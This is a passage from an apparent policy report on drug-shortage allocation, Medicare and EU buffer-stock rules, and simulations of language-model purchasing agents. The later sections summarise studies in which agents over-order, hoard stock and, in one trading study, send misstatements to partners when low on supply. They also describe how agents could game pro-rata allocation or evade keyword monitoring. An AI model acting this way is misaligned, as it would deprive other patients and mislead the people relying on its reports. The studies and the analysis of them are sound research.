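Committees became much more common during COVID-19, but their rules varied. When the antiviral drug remdesivir was scarce, 98% of the hospitals in one survey formed a committee to allocate it. 47% used first come, first served, which Minnesota rejects for cancer drugs, and 22.7% used a lottery. A Utah health system did better by coordinating COVID-19 treatments across the state so that patients at a small rural hospital had the same chance of getting them as those at an academic center.

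Children's cancer centers had Unguru's framework to follow when methotrexate ran short in 2023, after the same Intas shutdown that cut off cisplatin. Menig, Militano and colleagues surveyed these centers that summer for *Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children's Oncology Group Institutions* (2023). Of the 67 US centers that replied, 51 were affected and 16 were not, an imbalance that transfers could reduce. Of the 32 that had taken special measures, 5 could not accept patients referred by other centers and 3 had sent patients elsewhere.

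Eleven of those 32 centers ranked patients "by age or disease". Some may have departed from the 2016 framework, which rejects age as a criterion, but the survey didn't cover how they ranked patients. The response rate was only 31%. Unguru, who helped write the survey report, and others noted that nobody knew whether centers had used published recommendations.

Even in the worst month of 2023, most patients starting treatment for advanced cancer received a platinum drug, while cisplatin use in head and neck cancers, which are often curable, fell steeply across the US Oncology Network. This pattern resembles the two-hospital example on a national scale, but it isn't proof, because the data on advanced cancer include carboplatin and many of those patients may also have had no good substitute.

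### What an agent could do from data

Some of Minnesota's recommendations are simple enough for a purchasing agent to apply, at least in part.

| Recommendation | What an agent could do from data | What needs clinical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the tier | Compare days on hand with the hospital's thresholds | Whether further measures would endanger patients |
| Conserve the drug | Find appointments that could share a vial | Whether a lower dose or longer interval is safe |
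| Finish current courses | Count the vials that scheduled doses will use | Whether a patient should stop treatment |
| Choose among patients | Very little | Prognosis, and whether a substitute would work |
| Share with other hospitals | Report stock and offer spare vials | Whose patients need the vials more |

Transfer offers are probably the most useful item, because Minnesota's procedure begins only when a hospital facing a shortage calls for help. An agent could offer stock before anyone asked. It would need data on other hospitals' supplies, and *Drug shortage management*, a 2021 interview study, concluded that a shared resource could show supplies across a region or state.

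An agent that knew only the number of courses and patients at each hospital would transfer too few courses. In the two-hospital example, such an agent would try to even out the coverage by sending six courses, leaving the city hospital with 14 for 20 patients and the rural hospital with 11 for 15. That would save about 2.9 lives, 60% of what sending ten would save. To justify sending the other four, someone has to tell the agent that the city patients have a good alternative.

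A language model could perhaps judge from the patients' records whether the rural hospital's need is greater than the city hospital's. But Minnesota prefers that the people who allocate a drug have no patients of their own in contention, so that treating doctors can remain advocates for their patients. A purchasing agent that serves only the city hospital is also an advocate. It could supply the stock count and propose a transfer, but it would be a poor choice to decide which hospital's need is greater.

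## Buffer stocks paid for or required by governments

A hospital with a good reserve of a medicine may never have to choose which patients receive it. The United States pays some hospitals to build reserves, and several European governments require drug companies to hold them. A reserve can also help patients elsewhere, but only if its owner builds it before the shortage and buys less once the shortage begins.

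### Buying 600 vials early or late

Suppose the hospital in the running example wants an extra 600 vials. If it adds 10 a week to its usual order for 60 weeks, and the factory has spare capacity, the factory makes 600 more vials than it otherwise would. If it orders all 600 on the morning of the inspection notice, the vials come out of the 1,200 in the wholesaler's depot. The other nine hospitals together use 90 vials a day. The table shows how long the depot's stock lasts if the factory ships nothing.

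| What the first hospital does | How long the depot supplies the other nine |
|---|---|
| Builds no reserve and orders as usual | 12 days |
| Builds the reserve early, then stops ordering when the factory closes | 13.3 days |
| Builds the reserve early, but keeps ordering as usual | 12 days |
| Orders 600 vials on the morning of the notice, then stops | 6.7 days |

The early reserve helps the other hospitals only if the first hospital uses it during the shortage instead of buying more. A purchasing agent following an ordinary reorder rule, with a fixed target of 720 vials, would replace each vial as patients used it, so the other nine hospitals would gain nothing. Someone has to tell the agent to let its stock fall during a shortage.

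Even a slow build-up can leave some patients without medicine if a busy factory has to make less of another drug. Wosińska and Tucker (2023) raised this problem in a letter to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. They wanted CMS to tell manufacturers which drugs might need more capacity and to check whether the change would cause shortages of other drugs.

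### Medicare's payment to small hospitals

The letter responded to a 2023 proposal to help hospitals of all sizes pay for a three-month buffer stock of any of 86 essential medicines. Wosińska and Tucker warned that the plan could cause shortages. If many health systems built reserves at once, manufacturers might be unable to fill the orders, and hospitals might respond by panic buying. They recommended a six-month stock, a staggered start, and no new reserves of drugs already in shortage.

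Hospitals complained about the administrative work, and CMS put the plan aside, according to Inside Health Policy. In April 2024, CMS proposed a version that covered a six-month stock and only applied to small independent hospitals. The final rule applies to hospital accounting years that began on or after October 1, 2024.

Restricting the payment to small hospitals made a surge in demand much less likely. Suppose factories can make 10% more of a drug than patients use. Giving every hospital an extra six months' supply would take all of that spare output for five years, by the same arithmetic as in the 40-week example. If the hospitals taking part use only 5% of the drug, building their extra stock would take three months.

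The regulation, in eCFR's *Payments to Hospitals Under the Prospective Payment Systems*, defines a small hospital as one with 100 or fewer beds and an independent hospital as one that does not belong to a group of health facilities under common control. The accounting firm Blue & Co. notes that critical access hospitals, which include many of the smallest rural hospitals, do not qualify. A qualifying hospital can store the medicines itself or pay a manufacturer, distributor or other intermediary to hold them.

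The 86 medicines come from a federal list for acute care. *Recommended CMS Actions to Support a Reliable and Domestic Supply* (Colvill and Roades, 2026) suggests later adding products used in other settings, such as cancer drugs. The payment therefore does little for a clinic worried about the supply of carboplatin, a cancer drug.

### What the payment leaves out

Medicare helps pay for holding the stock, but not for the medicines themselves. It pays only its own share of that cost, even though the reserve has to serve every patient in the hospital. Wosińska told the Senate committee that this limit and the unpaid work of tracking and reporting the stock discourage hospitals from taking part. She wants Congress to let Medicare pay the full cost as a fixed amount, so that hospitals don't have to document each expense.

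Suppose a small hospital uses two vials a day of a drug that costs $20 a vial. A six-month reserve is about 360 vials, or $7,200. Storage and the money tied up in stock cost $600 a year, and tracking costs another $500. Medicare patients accounted for 48% of US inpatient days in 2023, according to Colvill and Roades. If Medicare pays that share of the $600, the hospital receives $288 a year. It must cover the other $812 a year itself, plus the initial $7,200, which it recovers only when it draws down the reserve.

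These numbers are invented, but Wosińska and Tucker also expected the medicines to make up most of the cost. They thought the 2023 plan would mainly reward well-resourced hospitals that were already building reserves. Limiting the plan to small independent hospitals fixed that problem, but the hospitals that now qualify are often the least able to pay their share.

Reimbursing actual expenses also invites abuse. Wosińska and Tucker described how a wholesaler could overcharge a hospital for storage, which Medicare helps pay for, and return the money as a discount on something else. They also thought it wasteful to pay a Manhattan hospital to store drugs on site when it already gets daily deliveries from a warehouse. They recommended paying only for stock held by other companies, at a fixed rate, higher for bulky bags than for vials. CMS kept the option of storage at the hospital.

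### Protection against buying during a shortage

Medicare will not pay for a new reserve of a drug that is already in shortage, but it keeps paying for one that a hospital set up earlier. According to CMS's *Separate IPPS Payment for Establishing and Maintaining Access to Essential Medicines*, the agency posts a quarterly list of the products that count as in shortage. A hospital that wants to start a reserve in November checks the list posted around October 1.

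This rule has the right aim, but a drug that runs short in mid-October can apparently still qualify until the next list comes out. This gap is wider if buyers learn of a problem before the government declares a shortage, as they could with cisplatin in 2023.

Suppose the drug in the running example were on the list of 86 and the hospital were small enough to qualify. On the morning of the inspection notice, no one has declared a shortage. The regulation requires at least a six-month supply, about 1,800 vials, and the hospital has 120. An agent instructed to claim every available subsidy could order 1,680 vials, more than the depot holds and nearly three times the 600-vial order. The subsidy is probably too small to motivate such an order by itself, but it would give the hospital an official justification for one.

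Wosińska proposed a different way to reward early buyers in her January 2024 answers to the Senate Finance Committee. Medicare would score hospitals on how much stock they had on the date of the manufacturer's report to the FDA or of an earlier public sign of trouble. Medicare would choose the date for each shortage at the end of the year, so a hospital that started buying after the inspection notice would earn nothing for it. Since no one knows in advance which drugs will run short, the surest way to score well would be to hold reserves all the time.

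An agent could still gain by detecting supply problems before the public did, perhaps from a wholesaler's late deliveries, and buying just in time for the stock to be scored. Scoring hospitals on their average stock over the previous year would reduce that advantage. A separate rule would also be needed for the shortage itself, since a hospital with a high score might still keep buying. Wosińska and Tucker wanted CMS to encourage hospitals to draw down their reserves, but noted that checking this would require more reporting.

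The Duke-Margolis health policy institute (2023) suggested that Medicare could stop paying for a reserve once its drug went into shortage, though it warned of extra paperwork and unintended consequences. One might be that a hospital would lose its support just when its reserve became useful. CMS avoids this by continuing to pay during a shortage.

### How many hospitals have taken part

There seems to be no published count of hospitals that have claimed the buffer-stock payment. The nearest figure is for a separate Medicare payment for buying American-made N95 masks. For fiscal year 2024, fewer than 100 hospitals reported the information needed to claim it, according to CMS's *Ensuring Safety Through Domestic Security With Made in America Personal Protective Equipment* (2026).

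This suggests that hospitals will pass up a partial reimbursement if claiming it is too much trouble. The comparison is loose, because part of the trouble with masks is working out which products count as American-made, and the buffer-stock payment has no such condition. However, far fewer hospitals are eligible for the buffer-stock payment.

The payment may not last, as the same notice, published in January 2026, raised the possibility of replacing it with new payments for American-made supplies. The regulation still provided for the original payment in August 2026. Congress's Medicare advisers were skeptical from the start. Axios' *Medicare's plan to fix major drug shortages has big gaps, experts say* (2023) quoted them as calling Medicare payment policy "neither a sufficient, nor the best suited, mechanism" for securing essential medicines.

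### National stock rules in the European Union

Some European countries require companies to hold buffer stocks. Since 2021, France has required manufacturers to hold at least two months' stock of the most important medicines, and the regulator can raise this to four months. A German law passed in 2023 requires six months' stock of medicines sold under discount contracts with health insurers.

A government that pays for or requires a buffer stock is in much the same position as a hospital ordering for its own patients. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 packs of an antibiotic a month in a large country and 200 in a small neighbor, and can make at most 1,300. The large country passes a law requiring two more months of stock, or 2,000 packs. If the deadline is 20 months away, the manufacturer can meet it from spare capacity. If the deadline is 12 months away, the manufacturer needs 167 extra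 packs a month but can make only 100, so the other 67 have to come from existing customers. If it faces a fine only in the large country, the neighbor loses a third of its supply for a year.

The reserve might not help the neighbor later either. In a shortage, the law may keep the 2,000 packs in the large country. Without the law, the manufacturer could have sent them to whichever country needed them most. The packs may also be labeled in the wrong language for the neighbor. This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it happens. Measuring that would require data on manufacturers' shipments to each country before and after a new requirement.

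The European Commission addressed the problem in the Critical Medicines Act, which it proposed in March 2025. Under the proposal, a country's measures to secure its own supply must not harm other member states. Governments would have to consider this when deciding which medicines a stock requirement covers and when it takes effect. The requirements would also have to be proportionate and respect transparency and solidarity between countries.

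The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its negotiating position on the proposal in December 2025, and the European Parliament adopted its own in January 2026. The two institutions then had to agree on a common text before the proposal could become law, and that text could treat national stocks differently from the Commission's version.

The proposed safeguard rightly mentions timing, since the harmless and harmful laws in the example differ only by eight months. But "no harm to other countries" is hard to check, like the ban on exceeding "reasonable demands" in the US hoarding law. It might be more practical not to require companies to build stock faster than their spare production allows. Regulators would then need to know each company's capacity, which companies would have a reason to understate.

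### Runs on a released reserve

A government can also hold a reserve itself and release it in a shortage. In her Brookings paper, Wosińska warns that a release is likely to start a "bank run" on the drug, in which large hospital systems usually get to the product first. She argues that any government-funded stockpile should come with allocation rules, even if they only base each buyer's share on past purchases.

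Suppose the government holds 6,000 vials for the ten hospitals in the running example, enough for 60 days. It announces the release and fills orders as they arrive. Three hospitals have software that reads the announcement at once and orders 2,000 vials for each of them. Each of the three then has more than six months' supply, and the other seven get nothing. If the government had limited each hospital to its usual 70 vials a week, all ten would have been supplied for 60 days.

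The three hospitals may have acted reasonably. The release confirms that the shortage is serious, and each hospital can see that whatever it leaves will probably go to another buyer. Purchasing agents would speed up the buying. If all ten hospitals had one, who got the stock might depend on whose software checked the government's website most often.

Wosińska and Tucker recommend setting the allocation rules in advance and applying them automatically. Each hospital's share could be based on its past use, with adjustments for a local surge in demand or for children who have no alternative drug. A wholesaler or manufacturer would hold the stock, so no hospital could take more than its share at the outset.

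Even then, a rule based on recent purchases could penalise a hospital for using its reserve. Wosińska told the Senate committee that wholesalers often consider only the last three to six months of purchases. A rural hospital that buys 100 units once a year may get no allocation at all if its last order falls outside that period. A hospital that has used its buffer stock instead of ordering for four months would have the same problem. She suggests averaging purchases over 12 to 24 months instead.

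The federal government is trying to build a reserve with a six-month supply of the active ingredients for about 26 drugs. Hospitals can't use raw ingredients, so only manufacturers could draw on the reserve, which prevents a direct run on it by hospitals. But the reserve can't make up for lost production capacity when a filling line closes.

### Expiry and long shortages

A hospital can keep a reserve without wasting drugs if it always uses its oldest vials first. For a drug that keeps for two years, a six-month reserve then means only that each vial waits about six months longer on the shelf. Much more is wasted if the reserve is kept separate and never used. A hospital that uses 10 vials a day and keeps 1,800 untouched would have to replace 900 a year. At $3 a vial that costs only $2,700, but the 900 vials equal about a quarter of what its patients use in a year. When nobody replaces old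 stock, it can expire before it is needed, as happened with federal equipment that some hospitals received in 2020.

Many shortages last longer than any affordable reserve. CMS's January 2026 notice cites a Senate committee report that found shortages last about 1.5 years on average. Wosińska considers it too expensive to stock enough of every drug to last until supply recovers, so governments have to choose drugs that are both medically necessary and likely to run short.

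A six-month reserve can still last much longer than six months if some deliveries continue. If the hospital can buy a fraction $f$ of what it normally uses, a reserve of $B$ months lasts

$$T = \frac{B}{1-f}$$

months. With no deliveries, six months of stock lasts six months. If the hospital gets 60% of its normal supply, the stock lasts 15 months, and at two-thirds it lasts 18 months, the average length of a shortage. Conserving the drug would extend this further.

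A reserve may not stop the hospital from hoarding, because the hospital doesn't know how long the shortage will last. Suppose shortages last 18 months on average and are equally likely to end in any month, however long they have already lasted. The chance that one outlasts a three-month reserve is $e^{-3/18}$, or 85%. For a six-month reserve it is 72%. Both are far above the 1% threshold in the running example, so an agent following the newsvendor rule would keep ordering with either reserve if it expected few deliveries. Wosińska and Tucker similarly told Axios that a six-month stock would reduce panic buying by human buyers but not end it.

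Six months is nevertheless long enough for regulators to respond to the shortage. In 2023, the FDA authorized imports of Chinese cisplatin about six months after the Intas plant stopped production. A clinic with a six-month reserve could have treated its patients for most of that time without competing for the remaining supply.

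## Experiments with language models as buyers

Human buyers placed almost all the orders described so far. Simulations can show how language models make the same decision. In *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of drug shortages, one language model bought a medicine for a group of hospitals while others acted as the manufacturers and the FDA.

### A simulated drug shortage

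Each round of the simulation is a quarter of a year. Two to ten manufacturers start with just enough combined capacity to meet patients' needs. A disruption then cuts one factory's capacity, sometimes for several quarters. The FDA agent decides whether to make a public announcement. The undisrupted manufacturers decide whether to pay for more capacity, which is ready a quarter later, and the purchasing agent decides how much to order.

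| Agent | Aim | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Profit | Its own capacity, disruptions and orders; FDA announcements | Rivals' capacity and investments |
| Purchasing agent | Reliable supply at low cost | Total deliveries, its own stock, FDA announcements | Each factory's capacity, when a disruption will end |
| FDA | Short, mild shortages | Total orders and supply, number of disrupted factories | The hospitals' stock, factories' capacity and investments |

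Cui and colleagues list disruptions among the information unavailable to the purchasing agent. But the agent's prompt, printed in a longer version of the article (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), includes the number of factories affected, so the agent has more information than many hospitals would.

The simulation splits the total order equally among the factories. If a disrupted factory can't make its full share, the simulation passes the shortfall to factories with spare capacity. Suppose four factories can each make 25 units, patients need 100, and one factory loses 20% of its capacity. The factories can now make 95 units. The purchasing agent receives 95 whether it orders 100 or 130, and it can build a stockpile only after a manufacturer adds capacity.

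The simulation measures a shortage as orders minus supply. For example, the shortage is 5 units if the agent orders 100 and 35 if it orders 130, although patients receive the same amount in both cases. An agent that tries to stockpile therefore increases the measured shortage without taking medicine from anyone.

A unit costs 1 to buy and 0.1 a quarter to store, and the penalty for each unit of unmet need is 1.1, or 11 times the quarterly storage cost. In the running example, a missing vial costs 100 times as much as a surplus one, so a real hospital may have a stronger reason to stockpile than the simulated one.

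### How well the simulation matches FDA records

Cui and colleagues compared the simulation with 51 real shortages from 2023 and 2024, running each case three times. As a baseline, they asked the same language model to forecast the whole course of each shortage in one step.

In 11 of the shortages, a manufacturer had discontinued a product. For these, the simulated shortages with GPT-4o playing every role lasted 4.5% longer than the real ones on average, while the one-step forecasts were 28.3% too short. Simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were also more accurate than those models' one-step forecasts, though Gemini's simulated shortages were still 35.8% too short. In the other 40 shortages, for which the FDA listed no cause, the GPT-4o simulation was less accurate than the one-step forecasts, with durations 34.8% too short compared with 23.1%.

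The FDA's list records when a shortage began and ended but not what hospitals ordered, so even a perfect match with the list wouldn't show that the purchasing agent stockpiled as real hospitals do.

### Warnings before and after a shortage

The main experiment compared a policy where the FDA agent announced only confirmed shortages with one where it also warned of possible disruptions. The early warnings raised average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%, but total supply hardly changed. Manufacturers were too unsure of future demand to invest, while the purchasing agent had less to lose by ordering more because storage was cheaper than running out.

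This is what Wosińska fears from early warnings, although real US purchases fell on average after public reports of supply problems. The result has two weaknesses. It comes from the 40 cases in which the simulation matched the records worse than the baseline did. In its prompt, the purchasing agent was also told that it could stockpile, but only when there were credible signs of a shortage, such as FDA alerts. An agent that ordered more after an alert was largely doing as instructed, so the experiment can't show whether it would have stockpiled without the suggestion.

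In an example from Cui and colleagues, the agent responded to an announcement about an emerging shortage by ordering 30% more than normal to protect patients. It said that an order slightly above normal would not significantly disrupt the market. But this agent accounted for all the demand in the market, so its order raised total demand by 30%. The prompt required the agent to comment on the order's market impact, but that requirement evidently did not ensure a sound assessment.

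Removing all announcements also made results worse in the 11 discontinuation cases, where the average lag behind the real end of the shortage rose from 4.5% to 19.1%. Manufacturers invested less without a signal they trusted, and the purchasing agent kept stockpiling because it detected that deliveries were falling short.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret. Each simulation runs only as long as the real shortage did, and a shortage that hasn't ended by then counts as lasting one quarter longer. The largest possible lag is therefore 17% for a six-quarter shortage and 25% for a four-quarter one. An average of 19.1% suggests that few of the simulated shortages ended. Some may have continued only because the agent's extra orders count toward the shortage even when every patient has been treated.

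The simulation's most important limitation for studying hoarding is that one agent buys for every hospital, so it can stockpile but can't leave another hospital short. The simulation also omits wholesalers, so the agent can't empty a depot and doesn't face purchase limits for each customer.

### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

Most other experiments use the beer game, a classroom exercise from the mid-20th century. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to make. Players pay for the stock they hold and pay more for orders they can't fill. Deliveries take weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another.

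Small changes in what customers buy tend to become large swings in orders further up the supply chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. Suppose a hospital uses 70 vials a week and keeps two weeks' stock, and its use rises to 77. It orders 91 vials, 77 for the week and 14 to raise its stock to two weeks at the new rate. A wholesaler that serves only this hospital and follows the same rule orders 133, and the manufacturer then makes 259, so a 10% rise in use leads to a 270% rise in production.

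People often make the swings worse by neglecting the supply line, meaning stock they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a buyer is 100 vials short and deliveries take four days. If the buyer forgets earlier orders and orders 100 more each day until the first delivery arrives, 400 vials will be on their way.

Lee and colleagues identified shortage gaming as one cause of the bullwhip effect in real markets. The standard beer game can't reproduce that cause, because each supplier has only one customer, so it never has to divide its stock among competing buyers.

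### Average results and bad runs

Language models can play the beer game better than people on average. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Without special training, GPT-5 mini ran supply chains at 33% lower cost than the students did, and the small open model Qwen-3 4B ran them at 77% lower cost.

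The same model could still do much worse in one game than in another, even with the same customer demand and instructions. Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times, and the last column of the table gives the standard deviation of costs as a share of the average.

| Model running all four companies | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
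| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated games | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Across runs, orders varied most at the distributor and the factory, and the differences grew over time because an unusual order in one week changes the stock levels that every later order depends on. Orders still varied when customers bought exactly four units every week. A hospital that tested its agent only once might therefore see steady orders and approve an agent that later over-ordered.

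Long and colleagues tried to smooth out these differences by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers for each decision and using the most common one, but this did not help. They conclude that the problem was the model's unstable way of deciding, rather than random errors that cancel out. It overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected the supply line.

A spending limit of twice total customer demand was more effective. In the main comparison it cut Qwen's average cost by about 22% and its highest cost by 45%, although a budget limit saved the same model only 3% in an earlier test. Savings for three other models ranged from 25% to 41%. The limit worked by blocking very large orders after a company had run out of stock. It was easy to choose because customer demand in the game was known. In an epidemic, the same rule might block a hospital's orders for medicine that patients need.

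### Why the orders swing

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested two DeepSeek and two GPT models in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, running each set-up 32 times for 20 rounds. When the same model ran all four companies, the variance of orders rose along the chain by between 74% and 82%, depending on the model. The models' orders were much steadier than those of people in earlier experiments, but the models also neglected the supply line (goods ordered but not yet received).

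When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger reasoning model to just one company in the chain, whether the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that company's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose above that of a chain with no strong model. If this carries over to hospitals, a large health system with the best agent could save money partly by making its suppliers' work harder, and other customers might bear some of the cost.

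The game scored each company on its own costs, so an agent that reduced them was doing its job, though Jiang and colleagues describe the models as self-interested. The experiment did not include a group of agents told to reduce the whole chain's costs, which would be needed to tell how much of the behavior came from the objective.

Some errors lead to orders that are too small. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, gave five older models the newsvendor problem, in a version where the best order is above average demand. Most stayed too close to the average. They measured this with an anchoring factor $\alpha$ in

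$$q = \mu + (1-\alpha)(q^* - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is average demand, $q^*$ is the best order and $q$ is the actual order. For the hospital that uses 70 vials a week and should hold 93, GPT-4.1's factor of 0.405 gives about 84. GPT-4o's factor of 1 gives 70, with no reserve at all.

When the same models managed stock over many periods with unpredictable deliveries, some made the opposite mistake. Qwen-2.5-72B held almost seven periods' worth of stock on average but ran out in 26% of periods. DeepSeek-V3 held less than two periods' worth and ran out in 54%. The same model may err in different directions on different tasks, so a hospital can't assume that it will be cautious or reckless in general.

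### Sharing information

Agents usually ordered more steadily when they could see more of the supply chain. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, all four models' orders varied less when they could see the other companies' stock and unfilled orders, and a strong model's costs no longer conflicted with the chain's costs. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller swings in most models' orders when information was shared, although GPT-4o tended to copy its partners' orders.

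Long and colleagues found that showing every company the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone.

These findings support giving purchasing agents better data, but only in supply chains where companies gain by coordinating. If a hospital learns that the depot holds just 1,200 vials, it could order only what it needs or rush to buy before other hospitals do. These experiments can't show which the hospital would do, because in the beer game no rival can take the stock.

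Long and colleagues got their best results by training one shared model on experience from all four companies. When they trained a separate model for each company on its own costs, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. But the most successful version of the shared training also scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it, so the benefit may have come from learning how all four positions work rather than from giving weight to the other companies' costs.

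### MANGO Arena and a fire at the supplier

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapted a factory-management game in which the companies can also post public messages. Three small models from late 2026 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) each played six games, and in three of the six a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

Every model's orders varied more than customer demand, with 7 to 25 times its variance at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. A standard restocking rule also amplified the variance, by about 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier.

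Much of the variation in the models' orders came from ordering in batches. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing for two periods and then 24 units in each of the next two, even though small orders cost no more per unit. A wholesaler that saw such a jump during a shortage could easily mistake it for panic buying.

A keyword search flagged five messages as possible hoarding, but all five turned out to be harmless when read. In one, a supplier was explaining why it was slowing production. The search is only weak evidence that the agents didn't intend to hoard, because it can miss a plan described in unexpected words, and an agent can intend to hoard without saying so. The agents also knew that the game recorded rule violations.

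Amar's most useful finding may be that two runs of the same game, with the same model and the same customer demand, could differ enormously. In one case, the supplier's orders varied 8 times as much as demand in the first run and 134 times as much in the second. The fire seemed to multiply the factory's swings about sixfold in the second set of runs but made almost no difference in the first. Some failed calls to the models were also recorded in the early results as decisions to order nothing.

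### A warning that may be false

Most of these experiments have no equivalent of the ambiguous inspection notice in the running example. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, added an uncertain warning to a version of the beer game with a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, every company learns of a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, the estimate changes to 70% or 30%.

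The companies use four units a day on average. In a simple benchmark, only the importer adds stock, and it adds the chance of closure multiplied by the expected loss. At a 50% chance, that is $0.5 \times 3 \times 4 = 6$ units. Adding half that amount worked slightly better, because the extra stock also costs money when the port stays open.

The researchers ran four recent models on ten sequences of customer demand. The table shows how much more each chain ordered than the benchmark when the day-15 update pointed toward the port, and how much the warnings changed expected cost.

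| Model | Extra orders | Change in cost | Demand sequences with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times the benchmark | +3% | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | +4% | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | +7% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | +16% | 10 of 10 |

The increases for the two Claude models were too consistent to be due to chance, but those for the two GPT models could be. No model gained on average even when the port closed, and false alarms accounted for 44% to 90% of the losses.

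Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus but lost much more. It placed most of its extra orders too late to arrive before the closure and kept over-ordering while the port was closed. It also gave little weight to stock already on its way, counting 27% of it at the importer, compared with 34% for people in a classic experiment and 47% to 90% for the other three models across the chain.

The Sonnet wholesaler's orders drew stock away from the importer, the company that most needed a reserve. After one kind of warning that proved right, the importer's unfilled orders were three times what they would have been without the warning. Joo and colleagues compare this to shortage gaming. The harm is similar, but the wholesaler had no rival customer and no allocation rule to exploit.

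Every agent's prompt gave the goal as the lowest total cost for all four companies, so an agent doesn't have to serve only its own principal to over-order on a warning. An instruction to consider everyone may not prevent over-ordering if the agent misjudges how its orders affect the rest of the chain.

The benchmark would be too small for a hospital because a day's delay in the typhoon game costs only twice as much as a day's storage, while a missing vial in the running example costs 100 times as much as a surplus one. A reserve three times the benchmark is a mistake in the game but could be sensible for a single hospital's patients. The finding that stock can end up in the wrong place when every company reacts to the same warning does carry over.

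### Agents that compete for scarce supply

A few experiments more closely resemble rivalry between hospitals, though none involves medicines. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies agents that overuse a shared energy resource. It describes the earlier GovSim experiments, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource they drew on. It also calculates what a single planner would do, to check that the agents could have sustained the energy resource. A hoarding experiment would need the same check, because patients may go without medicine in a severe shortage even if every hospital orders responsibly.

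The agents in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) traded with one another and relied on their partners to restock. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter of its range, the odds of its sending a misaligned message, such as a misstatement to a partner, were 1.58 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). Similarly, a hospital's agent that was running low might exaggerate its patients' needs when asking a supplier for more, which could affect how the supplier allocates its stock.

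The evidence is tentative. When other language models judged the same messages, the estimate fell to between 1.10 and 1.36, with confidence intervals that were consistent with no effect. The study also can't show whether agents misstated facts to get supplies or stopped checking them when stock was low. A hospital would fix these two problems differently, even though a supplier would receive the same false request either way.

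*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a contest that resembles pro rata allocation. Several agents bid for a fixed capacity, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. In theory, selfish bidding can waste up to a quarter of the value that the agents could achieve together. Higher bids raise the price in this contest, but a hospital that inflates its order pays only for the vials it receives, so the contest gives agents less reason to exaggerate than a real shortage would.

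### Three causes of excess orders

Suppose a purchasing agent orders 600 vials on the morning of the inspection notice. It may have forecast poorly, for example by treating a busy week as a lasting trend or overlooking an order already on its way. It may have forecast well but been instructed to consider only its own hospital's supply, so that even a small chance of running out justifies a large reserve. Or it may need only 150 vials but expect the wholesaler to ship a quarter of each order, so it deliberately orders four times what it needs.

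*Supply Chain Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the gaming order. If suppliers ration pro rata and unfilled orders carry no penalty, a customer's best order is its need divided by the fill rate it expects, up to its capacity. A customer that needs 150 vials and expects a fill rate of 25% would order 600, if its capacity allows.

Poor forecasting, narrow instructions and gaming of the allocation rule can all produce the same excessive order, so an experimenter has to change one condition at a time. If the excess disappears when the agent receives a correct forecast, poor forecasting caused it. If it disappears when the instructions count patients at every hospital, the narrow instructions caused it. If the order falls from 600 to 150 when the wholesaler switches to fixed shares, the agent was gaming the allocation rule. The agent also has to know how long the disruption will last, because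 otherwise a low fill rate could be a legitimate reason to expect a longer shortage and order more.

| Experiment | Poor forecasting | Instructions that value only one's own supply | Gaming of allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Partly, but the prompt suggests stockpiling | No, one agent buys for everyone | No rival customers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, the best order is known | Not tested | No allocation rule in the newsvendor test |
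| Long and colleagues | Yes, orders vary even with constant demand | Not separately from the effects of training | No rival customers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, agents neglect the supply line | Partly, but no group has a shared goal | No rival customers |
| Amar | Yes, but results vary greatly between runs | Not tested | Only if an agent mentions it in a message |
| Joo and colleagues | Yes, with a benchmark for the response | Ruled out, since all agents have a shared goal | No rival customers |

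In this table, "poor forecasting" also covers cases where agents had a good forecast but used it badly. For example, the agents in the typhoon game knew the exact chance of a closure and still ordered too much.

None of these experiments has agents for different hospitals ordering from the same short supply of medicine. Researchers could test this with the depot in the running example, using ten agents that each buy for one hospital and read the same inspection notice. They could instruct the agents to protect either their own patients or everyone's, and have the wholesaler use either pro rata allocation or fixed shares. They would run all four combinations, sometimes with a false alarm as the notice, and record each agent's forecast before it ordered. They would also need several models and many repetitions, since Amar found that three repetitions were too few to tell whether a fire had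 made any difference.

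## Ways to constrain an agent that buys for one hospital

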